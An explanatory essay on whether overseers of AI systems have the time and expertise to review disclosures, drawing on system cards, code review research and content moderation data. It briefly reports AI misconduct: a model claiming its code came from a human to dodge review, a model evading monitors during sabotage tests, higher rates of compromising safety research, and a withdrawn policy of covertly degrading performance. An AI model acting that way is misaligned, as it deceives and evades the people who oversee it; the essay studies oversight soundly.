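# Matching AI transparency to the time and expertise of overseers

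## What must overseers of AI read, and how much time do they have?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means noticing problems in AI systems and acting on them. An *overseer* is anyone who does this, whether for ten seconds or for a career. For example, a programmer reads AI-written code before it goes into a product, a government office studies a developer's safety tests, and someone at a laptop clicks "allow" or "deny" when a program is about to delete a file.

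All overseers of AI depend on *disclosure*, the information about a system that its developer or operator gives them or publishes. Critics have long complained that AI companies disclose too little. But the largest developers now also publish book-length safety reports, and AI systems leave records of their work faster than people can read them. The people who receive all this may not have the time and knowledge to find what is wrong in it.

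An overseer's *time budget* is the time available for one item or document. The *review load* is the number and size of the items the overseer must judge in a given period. A few hundred yes-or-no prompts a day are a heavy load even though each one is tiny, while a 300-page report may arrive only every few weeks and take a whole day to review.

### Who the overseers are

The overseer with the least time is the user of an *AI agent*, an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Before some of those steps, the software pauses and shows a permission prompt, typically the command it is about to run, and the user allows or refuses it. This arrangement is common enough that *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, has a section for people who approve steps as the agent works. Approving is the quickest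 way to let the work continue, so it is tempting to *rubber-stamp* a step, meaning to approve it without examining it.

A code reviewer gets more to look at. Programmers on a shared project submit each change as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the program that a colleague examines before merging it. The reviewer sees the altered lines and a description of their purpose, and can accept the change, reject it or ask for another attempt. Agents now write many of these changes, which lengthens the queue. They can also mislead the reviewer about what is in it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company lists a case in which Claude attempted to claim that its code came from a human, to avoid a second review. (A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with an AI model on its abilities, tests and risks.)

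Developers also have their own safety staff, who can see far more than outsiders can, including full logs of what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down along the way. No team could read all of that, so software goes through it first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automatic monitoring of all tool use by Astra models within the company, which pages a human who can stop the work. Passing an item from an automatic check to a human for a decision is called *escalation*. It makes the amount of reading manageable, but it also means that staff mostly see what the monitor flags. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

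Outside evaluators test a model at the developer's invitation and report what they find, and the developer decides what to do about it. Their time budgets are rarely public, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes exact dates. SecureBio, which assesses the risk that people will misuse AI in biology, received access to the model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, got updated versions on November 6 and handed in its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. In those weeks SecureBio discovered that an early version, running without its separate biological filters, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. (Versions with the full set of production safeguards had refused them all along.)

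Regulators and other officials read what developers give them, by law or by choice, and they can impose bans. After the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an emergency US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut both down for every user worldwide to comply. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, recounts these events.

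Journalists have no power to stop a release and decide only whether there is a story. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its counterpart to a system card, Fortune (2025) asked what had happened to the promise Google made at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such information. Google replied on April 2 that a card was "forthcoming", but had still not published one a week later. After the card came out, Fortune reported an AI governance expert's complaint that it was meager.

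Members of the public can read the same published documents as the journalist, and must decide whether to use a system and how much to trust it. Few will open a system card, so most rely on an *expert intermediary*, a specialist who examines the full material and reports a judgment to others. Simula's researchers did this for the Fable 5 card, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does it for nearly every major card.

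### Disclosed, read, caught

How much a developer discloses, how much of it anyone reads, and how many faults those readers catch are separate quantities. They are easy to confuse, so a long report can be mistaken for a well-examined one.

Readers sometimes do catch a problem that a developer discloses. In the original Fable 5 card, Anthropic said that when its filters detected work on building rival frontier models, it would make Claude less effective at the task without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Readers objected furiously, and Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mowshowitz's complaint that the company had buried the disclosure inside the card seems half right. In the revised card, the section on new safeguards begins fairly early, on page 13, but the executive summary mentions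 only the safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Other disclosures are public but less prominent. The same card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks, meaning to work against attempts to test it. Simula counts this among several declines in safety that Anthropic reported "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The executive summary supports that criticism for the sevenfold figure, which it omits while describing the model's alignment (broadly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) as "roughly comparable" to that of a recent predecessor. Simula also cites the handling of self-harm, but the criticism is weaker there because Anthropic admits to "some regressions" in the summary itself.

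Overseers can also catch faults that no published document mentions. SecureBio found the missing refusals by testing the model, weeks before the public could read anything about it.

System cards also contain plain mistakes. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. Nobody knows how many such errors remain, so nobody can state the *detection rate* for readers of system cards, which is the share of real faults they catch. To measure it, researchers need to know how many faults there were to begin with, for instance because they planted them.

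### How long the documents have become

The programmer Simon Willison noted in *System Card* that Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, had 244 pages. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 by Mowshowitz's count, and a revision issued two days after publication ends on page 317. The revision's chapter on alignment takes up 119 pages, about as many as the entire Opus 4 card.

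Growth has not been steady since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, is more than 200 pages long. The company's newest card came with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Judging by the contents list of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card's headings go five levels deep, down to a section 6.6.2.1.1 on whether the model guards its own goals.

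OpenAI's system cards are shorter than Anthropic's but still long. In the PDF of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the chapter on dangerous capabilities doesn't start until page 71. OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), appeared on November 17 and has a separate web page for each of its many sections. Google DeepMind puts its full test results in separate safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, such as the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which the company intends to contain only "essential information". Comparing page counts across companies is therefore a little unfair, since a short Google card may summarize a longer report.

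Google's arrangement is an example of *layered disclosure*, which offers the same information at several levels of detail, from a short summary to the full record. Similarly, Anthropic opens the Fable 5 card with a two-page executive summary, and OpenAI issued a short safety overview alongside the full Astra card.

### A working day for one card

An adult reading at average speed would need about 6.3 hours to read the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card from beginning to end. Its text contains about 581,000 characters, or some 90,000 words at roughly 6.4 characters per word, counting spaces and punctuation. In a 2019 review of studies of reading speed, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put the average for adults reading English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. An overseer who spent an eight-hour workday on the card would have about 1.7 hours left to think about it.

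The table shows the same calculation for other cards. The figures for the two older Anthropic cards are based on the assumption that these cards have as many words per page as the Fable 5 card.

| Card | Published | Pages | Words (estimate) | Hours at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 | 34,000 | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 | 69,000 | 4.8 |
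| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 | 90,000 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | more than 71 | 39,000 | 2.7 |

These figures could be too high or too low. Nobody needs to read the seven pages of contents in the Fable 5 card, or the list of blocked web addresses at the end. But 238 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and much of the card is charts, test results and specialist terms. At half that pace, the card takes 12.6 hours to read, more than a day and a half of work.

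Few overseers have even one free day. The share of a document they can read is their available time multiplied by their reading speed, divided by the document's length. In one hour, a reader gets through about 14,300 words, which is 37% of the Astra card but only 16% of the Fable 5 card. The share of faults they catch is smaller, because it equals the share read multiplied by the chance of noticing a fault on a page they have read. If that chance were 50% (a number chosen only for illustration), the reader would find 8% of the faults in the Fable 5 card in an hour. This assumes that faults are spread evenly through the text, which they surely are not. A specialist who knows where to look can find much more than 8% in the same time, and a novice who cannot tell a worrying result from a normal one will find less.

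New cards also come out often. After the Fable 5 card of June 9, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30 and another *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on July 24. Between September 1 and November 17, anyone following just Anthropic and OpenAI had at least six new documents to read: the Fable 5.1 and 5.2 cards, the Astra and GPT-6.2 cards, and two smaller OpenAI publications in October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Cards can also change after someone has read them. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three separate days in its first month.

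Even the most dedicated readers skip parts of system cards. Mowshowitz writes of the Fable 5 card that at 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure'" and pass over various things. By November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) was trying to leave out whatever looked exactly as expected, while granting that much of it has to be in the card in case something goes wrong. That is a fair defense of length, since a system card is partly a record to consult after an accident. Pages that no one reads at launch may prove useful a year later, but they don't help an overseer who has to reach a decision this week.

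The hours in the table cover only reading. To check a test result, an overseer also has to run the test again or at least examine the data behind it. SecureBio needed 18 days from first access to final report to assess one kind of risk in one model, and it had access to versions of the model that the public never gets. For some claims, no amount of time would be enough. Simula's researchers concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 card, because some of the headline figures depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that the company does not offer to the public.

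## What does code review show about time, size and familiarity?

Programmers have formally reviewed one another's code since the 1970s, and researchers have long studied what reviewers miss. There is no comparable record for readers of system cards.

### How a review runs

In the code inspections that Michael Fagan formalized in 1976, reviewers met in a room and each had an assigned role. Most companies now use a lighter process. A programmer who opens a pull request picks one or more reviewers, or lets software pick them. The reviewers read the change when they have time, on a screen that lists the altered files, usually in alphabetical order. They comment on specific lines, and the programmer replies or revises the code until the reviewers reach a decision.

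Reviewers look for more than bugs. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites older research in which 75% of the defects found in review made code harder to change later but didn't make it malfunction. Review is also how many programmers learn what their colleagues are doing. A review that misses a bug may therefore still have been useful, but for someone overseeing an AI system, the missed problems are what matter.

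Researchers count the bugs that reviewers miss in two ways, though the most quoted numbers in the field come from neither. They either plant bugs, which gives a true detection rate, or search a project's history for bugs that came to light after a review. Searching the history covers far more code, but it leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught and the ones that nobody has found yet.

### Size and speed

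Those numbers come from a Smart Bear Software study at Cisco, where 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to the conferencing product MeetingPlace over ten months ending in May 2006. Smart Bear's summary on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the company also made the review tool the developers used, so it had an interest in showing that reviews with such tools work. The tool logged the lines covered, hours spent and defects found in each review.

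Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines once a review covered more than 200 lines. Smart Bear advised reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. The average review in the study was 1,280 lines, though a few enormous reviews may have raised that average. Fast reviewers also found fewer defects per line. Conley, a blogger who took notes on the full study, reports that reviewers going faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Smart Bear recommended a maximum of 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suspected that anyone going faster than 1,000 was not looking at the code at all.

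Smart Bear's other rule, to stop after an hour, comes mostly from arithmetic, because reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes 60 minutes. The company says that many other studies support the rule, but the summary includes no measurement of reviewers tiring during the hour.

These findings rely on defects found per 1,000 lines, which is not a detection rate because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. A 2,000-line change may include long stretches of routine code with few defects. Finding bugs can also be the cause of a slow review rather than the result of one, since the reviewer has to stop and write each bug up.

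Defects found per line would fall with reading speed even if fast and slow readers were equally productive, because defects per line equal defects per hour divided by lines per hour. Smart Bear says to expect about 15 defects an hour, and more only in reviews of under 150 lines. At a steady 15 an hour, someone reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per 1,000 lines, and someone reading 600 finds 25. On this reading, the Cisco developers found a roughly fixed number of defects per hour, and giving them more code without more time only lowered the share they caught. This is probably more useful than a 400-line limit to anyone with a fixed time budget.

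Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, had better data. They analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers using the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own work and record their time and defects. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for differences in the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers caught more than half of the defects in their code. This is still a correlation, because the developers chose their own pace. It also may not apply to reviewing a colleague's large program, since these developers were checking small programs they had written themselves.

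*Modern Code Review*, a textbook page by Duerschmid, turns the Cisco numbers of 400 lines and 60 minutes into "rigid numerical limits". In newer data, smaller changes weren't always safer. Rahman and colleagues checked whether the files in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects soon needed a bug fix. The rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty.

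However, their measure of a missed bug is very loose. They counted a bug as missed if the next pull request to touch the file included a change to it with a word such as "fix" or "error" in the description. By that standard, reviewers had missed something in 57% of the files. Many tiny pull requests may be hurried patches to files that already had problems, in which case their poor record has little to do with how well they were reviewed.

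### Where reviewers look, and what they look for

A file's place in an alphabetical list is unrelated to how hard its bugs are to see, so file order can be used to test reviewers' attention. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) did this in *First Come First Served*. They gave 106 people, most of them software developers, the same change to review. It consisted of five Java files with under 300 lines in total and contained two planted bugs, which the researchers did not mention. One bug denied some customers a discount they were due, and the other doubled the cost of shipping to the UK. The researchers randomly assigned one of the two buggy files to come first in the list and the other to come last.

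When the discount bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 reviewers found it (61%). When it was in the last file, 18 of 50 did (36%). Reviewers were assigned an order at random, so position must have caused most or all of that gap. The shipping bug showed a smaller difference, 52% against 43%, which could easily be luck. On average, the first file was visible on reviewers' screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% of participants did not believe position had affected whether they found the discount bug.

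So the experiment establishes an effect for only one of the two bugs. Later accounts tend to leave this out. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, write that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be found. But Fregnan's team reported 64% lower *odds* of finding the discount bug when its file came last, where the odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't.

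In real projects, the effect of position looks much smaller. Rahman and colleagues found that the share of files needing a later fix rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Even that rise could partly reflect the kinds of files that come late in alphabetical order, such as tests. They also found that reviewers gave each file less attention as changes grew, with each extra file in a pull request cutting the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%.

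Participants in the experiment caught only 48% of the planted bugs, which is at least as striking as the effect of file order. The change was well within Smart Bear's limit, and most participants had all the time they wanted, yet 30 of the 106 found neither bug. Fregnan's team had already excluded people who left no comments and gave up within ten minutes. Reviewers who spent longer did no better than those who finished sooner.

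People also overlook faults because they are thinking about something else. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when something went wrong, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a scrambling method that attackers broke long ago. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into four groups. One group got no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these also had to work through a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen for this code.

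| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report an eightfold increase, but that is again a ratio of odds. Across both flaws, reviewers without instructions caught 12% of what they could have caught, while those with instructions caught 54%, or four and a half times as much. This is still a very large effect for one short instruction. The effect is causal because the groups differed only by chance and by what the researchers told them.

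The checklists added no measurable benefit, although both had items that covered the two flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show whether reviewers told to look for security flaws would have missed more ordinary bugs, because none were planted in the code.

Some reviewers without instructions assumed that security was someone else's job. One wrote of the MD5 flaw, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators could easily make the same assumption about one another. If the main result carries over to long documents, someone reading a system card will do better with a specific question in mind than by reading from the beginning and hoping to notice a problem.

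The evidence that more time helps is weaker than one might expect. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to notice the logged password but no more likely to notice the use of MD5. Reviewers chose how long to spend, so the link with the password may only reflect that conscientious people are both slower and better at reviewing. Neither team assigned review time at random, which they would have needed to do to find out what extra time does.

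### Experience and familiarity with the code

Most of the evidence on experience comes from project histories. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, studied 28,127 reviews of changes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, adopted in 2013. Starting from each later bug fix, they used an algorithm to trace the faulty lines back to the change that had introduced them. By this method, 54% of the reviews had let a bug through. (When they checked a sample by hand, 9% of the suspects that the algorithm had picked out were innocent, for example because the fix had only altered a comment.)

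The 54% figure is the share of reviews after which at least one bug turned up. It is not the share of bugs that reviewers missed, because it does not count the bugs they caught.

Reviewers missed bugs more often when the change was larger, when they had more pending requests, and when they had completed fewer reviews. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it implies that doubling the length of a change raises the chance of a missed bug by about 7 percentage points, while doubling the reviewer's queue raises it by only about 1 point and doubling the reviewer's experience lowers it by about 1. Longer changes also contain more bugs to miss, so part of the 7-point increase doesn't reflect worse reviewing. All the factors in the model together explained only about 13% of the variation between reviews.

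Familiarity with the code under review was less clearly linked to catching bugs than general experience was. Kononenko and colleagues expected that people who had often reviewed a particular part of Mozilla's software would miss fewer bugs there. They had to drop this measure from their analysis of the whole project because it overlapped too heavily with the others. In Firefox for Android, where they could keep it, having reviewed a part more often was associated with missing slightly more bugs.

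Reviewer seniority seems more promising. Changes to Mozilla's core infrastructure needed an additional "super review" from one of about 30 senior developers. These changes were about 14 percentage points less likely to cause bugs, although one would expect them to be riskier than most. A super review also meant that more people looked at the code, so expertise may explain only part of the difference. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) describes how Mozilla has since reorganized its review process, with major changes from 2018 on, so none of these figures can be taken to describe its reviews today.

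*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites work in which software had more defects after release when its reviewers were less familiar with the project. But findings of this type have proved fragile. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated a study by Shane McIntosh and others that had linked poor reviewing to later defects, first using the same data from the programming toolkit Qt and then using data from Google's Chrome browser. The link varied from one release to the next, and it depended on which of many overlapping measures the analysts kept in the model. Models without any measures of reviewing predicted defects as well or better.

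Krutauz and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Changes that nobody discusses tend to be in files that have had many bugs before, and such files go on to have more. Anyone who compares discussed with undiscussed changes is then largely comparing less bug-prone files with more bug-prone ones. This makes project histories a poor way to find out how much review or expertise helps, but it doesn't prove that either is useless.

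The two experiments avoid that problem, and years of experience did not predict who found the planted faults in either one. Specific knowledge looks more important. Among the 33 reviewers whom Braz and colleagues left without instructions, the only one who spotted the logged password worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake. Reviewers who missed the use of MD5 most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. People who dealt with security in their daily work found the MD5 flaw more often, although the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for all the other factors together. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that knowing what a particular kind of fault looks like helps an overseer more than a long career does.

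### Code review in 2026

All these reviewers were reading code that people had written at human speed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change submitted by a person at Meta had 105.9% more lines in 2026 than a year earlier, and that each developer was producing 51% more changes a month. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer's output in lines has roughly tripled. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, though they don't state the amount in the text, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues all work at Meta and are presenting its tool for automatically approving low-risk changes, so they have a reason to emphasize the backlog. But their figures come from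 the company's own records, which are better evidence of volume than anyone's impressions.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) collected developers' impressions of code review. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had very heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived also compared the present with the past.

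| Experience in code review | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
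| The description did not give needed context | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions have improved, presumably because agents write them, and testing is no worse. Respondents also said that authors now ignore their comments less often, but the interviewees, who had heavier loads, had the opposite impression. The two groups agree, though, on the main question, whether keeping up with reviews has become harder. Among respondents, 56% said it had, and 22% said it had become easier.

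The survey has limits. It covers one company, which encourages its developers to experiment with AI. Only 9% of the people who received the email gave usable answers, and those with the longest queues may have been especially keen to complain or too busy to reply. The comparisons in the table are based on 242 to 317 people per question, far fewer than the headline number, and rely on their memories of how things used to be.

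The survey item on thoroughness was "I didn't do as thorough of a review as I wanted", so it measures the gap between how thoroughly people reviewed and how thoroughly they wanted to. That gap can widen because reviewers read less carefully, or because they have become warier of AI-written code and want to read it more carefully than before. No one counted missed bugs, so the finding is good evidence that reviewers feel stretched but weak evidence about how many bugs they catch.

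Some evidence that doesn't rely on people's memories also suggests that AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

The typical respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends six to ten hours a week on reviews, enough to read 2,400 to 4,000 lines at 400 lines an hour. If the amount of code triples, as it may have done at Meta, the same reviewer needs 18 to 30 hours a week or has to read three times as fast. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from three companies spanning twenty years, but no plausible adjustment would eliminate the extra hours.

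In the survey, 82% of reviewers had used AI for reviewing, and most of them used it at least half the time. But those who used it more, or who more often saw AI comments on the changes they reviewed, did not report less difficulty keeping up. Reviewers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

AI review may still help. As Newman and colleagues point out, people with an overwhelming queue are the most likely to use it, and they might be further behind without it. When asked directly, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, against 4% who said the reverse, and 68% said it had made them faster. But 46% also worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. The survey does show that the tools have not yet solved the problem they helped to create.

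### What reviewers find helpful

Newman and colleagues also gave respondents a list of 14 remedies and asked which ones they had used or seen in use, and which two had helped most. For the top two, respondents most often chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, by hand or with AI (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context on what the author intended (26%). Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review.

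These percentages favor remedies that are already common, since few people can vouch for one they have never seen. Dividing each figure by the share of respondents who knew the remedy at first hand changes the order. Training and sessions for sharing knowledge come out on top: 12% had experience of them and 10% put them in their top two, so about five in six of those who had tried them were impressed. The equivalent figure is roughly 70% for context on the author's intent, 66% for self-review and 61% for blocking changes over a certain size. For more people or hours it is only 35%. (People who have seen few remedies have fewer to choose from, which may flatter the rare ones.)

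That last figure is surprising, given how many reviewers complain about time. But when asked separately about managing their own attention, respondents rated setting aside more time for reviews about as highly as being selective within a change or sticking to a smaller part of the code. Perhaps a reviewer who already knows the code gains more from an extra hour than from an extra colleague who has to learn it. These are all opinions about what helps, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any remedy led reviewers to catch more bugs.

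There is a little behavioral evidence on self-review. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change for reviewers beforehand, and the reviewers found almost no defects in those changes. Smart Bear considered whether the authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, or whether the explanations had lulled reviewers into checking only what the author pointed out. After reading 300 such reviews, the company settled on the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and asked about other parts of the code. That check is sensible, but a reviewer who argues with an author's notes can still miss whatever the notes leave out.

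Some reviewers now won't read a change without such preparation. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, few rejected a change merely because AI had written it. Respondents wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code once it was in the product. Without those, they tended to postpone or refuse the change, because reviewing it would mean doing the author's share of the work as well as their own.

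## What does content moderation show about decisions made in seconds?

Content moderators decide which posts can stay on a social media platform. Like code reviewers, they look for faults in other people's work, but they may make hundreds of decisions a day and have less than a minute for each. Someone who approves an AI agent's steps all day is in a similar position.

### A shift in the queue

Users and software flag posts that may break the platform's rules, and the posts go into queues for topics such as pornography or terrorism. A moderator opens the next post, compares it with a detailed rulebook and clicks a button. For *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) interviewed people who had done this work for Facebook. They could choose "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", which covered the post with a warning. Most moderators worked for outside contractors, whose quality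 auditors reviewed their decisions and scored them for accuracy.

Christopher Gray, who became a moderator in Dublin in 2017, remembers being required to average 30 to 60 seconds per post. Valera Zaicev handled posts from the former Soviet republics, which needed careful reading in several languages. His target was 60 to 80 posts a day, but it rose to 350 when his employer moved him to another building. Facebook denies that its contractors enforce quotas. Gray was suing the company at the time and Zaicev was considering it, so both had a reason to emphasize the pressure they were under.

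According to Facebook's own totals, users and software flagged more than 3 million posts a day in 2020, and about 15,000 moderators worked on Facebook and Instagram.

| Moderators | Posts per day | Time per post in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gray, normal day | 600–800 | 36–48 seconds |
| Gray, with a backlog | 1,000 | 29 seconds |
| Zaicev, first target | 60–80 | 6–8 minutes |
| Zaicev, later target | 350 | 82 seconds |
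| All 15,000, on average | 200 | 2.4 minutes |

The last row assumes that everyone works every day. With a five-day week, the average falls to 1.7 minutes. Breaks, training and repeat reviews lower it further, while posts that software handles without a reviewer raise it. An average of a minute or two fits Gray's account, since a pornography queue should move faster than one full of threats in Russian.

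Software has since taken over most of the easy removals. In the first half of 2025, automation accounted for 81% of the 23.8 million pieces of ordinary content that Facebook removed in the EU, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Automation handled 99% of spam removals but only 11% of removals for violence and incitement. The posts left to people are more often ones whose meaning depends on who is speaking and to whom, and 30 seconds may be too short to judge them. The report counts removals rather than reviews, so it can't be used to update the times in the table.

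### How often moderators get it wrong

In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that moderators decided wrongly in more than one case in ten. At 3 million posts a day, that is more than 300,000 mistakes a day. Yet Facebook's usual goal for its moderation sites was 98% accuracy, and Gray says he lost his job because his score had fallen to the mid-90s.

That score measures agreement with an auditor, who may also be wrong. Gray once deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest, believing it showed a violent death. The auditor saw no proof that the baby was dead, marked the deletion as an error and restored the picture. Moderators could dispute such rulings, and one in Florida estimates he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, a moderator marked correct on 94 of 100 decisions would reach the 98% target through disputes alone.

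More recent figures mostly count reversals. Platforms have reversed nearly 50 million decisions since 2024 after users appealed, according to a European Commission figure reported in Szczepanski (2026), *DSA : Strengthening Platform Moderation*. Independent dispute bodies in the EU reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platforms in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Neither figure measures how often moderators make mistakes, because software made many of the original decisions and users seldom appeal a decision they think is right.

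The evidence that tighter quotas cause more errors is thin and rests on moderators' recollections. Zaicev says that quality declined when his target rose, and that moderators under such pressure tend to leave up posts that should perhaps come down. But the move also ended his daily contact with Facebook employees who knew the region, and his new supervisors did not recognize its slurs or its terrorist groups. Either change could have made his work worse. Other moderators told Bloomberg that they streamed movies while working to pay as little attention as possible, which may have had more to do with the content they were reviewing than with the pace.

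### Language and local knowledge

The clearest failures of expertise in Barrett's report concern language. In 2020 Facebook's moderators understood just over 50 languages between them, while the platform supported more than 100. They relied on the company's translation software for the rest.

The worst case was Myanmar, where Facebook had no more than a few moderators who spoke Burmese during the military's ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. At first the company did not heed local groups' warnings about propaganda on the platform. United Nations investigators later said that Facebook had played a "determining role". By 2020 it had brought in more than 100 Burmese-speaking moderators for 23 million users, or at most 230,000 users per moderator, which is not far from its worldwide average of 167,000. With only five moderators, each would have had 4.6 million users, and even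 a perfect rulebook would have made little difference.

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to expose gaps like this. It requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, the moderators' qualifications, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. Since early 2026, the reports have had to follow a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the first set, which covers eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025.

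With these staffing figures, an outsider can't simply divide a country's posts by the number of moderators who can read them. A moderator who knows three languages can be counted three times. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, listed all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% work exclusively in it. Some of its Spanish speakers also handle posts from outside the EU. X listed more English speakers than moderators, and YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining the term.

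Platforms often report no accuracy figures by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

The overall accuracy figures are also easy to misread. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated systems but only 52% recall, which is the share of rule-breaking posts they detect. Both figures can be right because most posts follow the rules. If 10 posts in 10,000 break the rules, and a filter catches five of them and flags nothing else, it classifies 9,995 posts correctly. Its accuracy is 99.95%, even though it missed half of the rule-breaking posts. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and comments, which is so low that it may reflect an unusual method of calculation.

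Expertise can also come from outside the platform. National regulators in the EU certify organizations with experience of illegal content as *trusted flaggers*, and platforms must give their notices priority. By Meta's figures, 79% of the 401 notices that trusted flaggers sent about Facebook in the first half of 2025 led to a removal. Of the 654,000 notices from everyone else, 19% led to a removal or restriction. However, Meta left out 339 trusted flagger notices that it couldn't assign to Facebook or Instagram because of a technical fault, and none of those led to any action. If all of them concerned Facebook, the trusted flaggers' share would fall to 43%.

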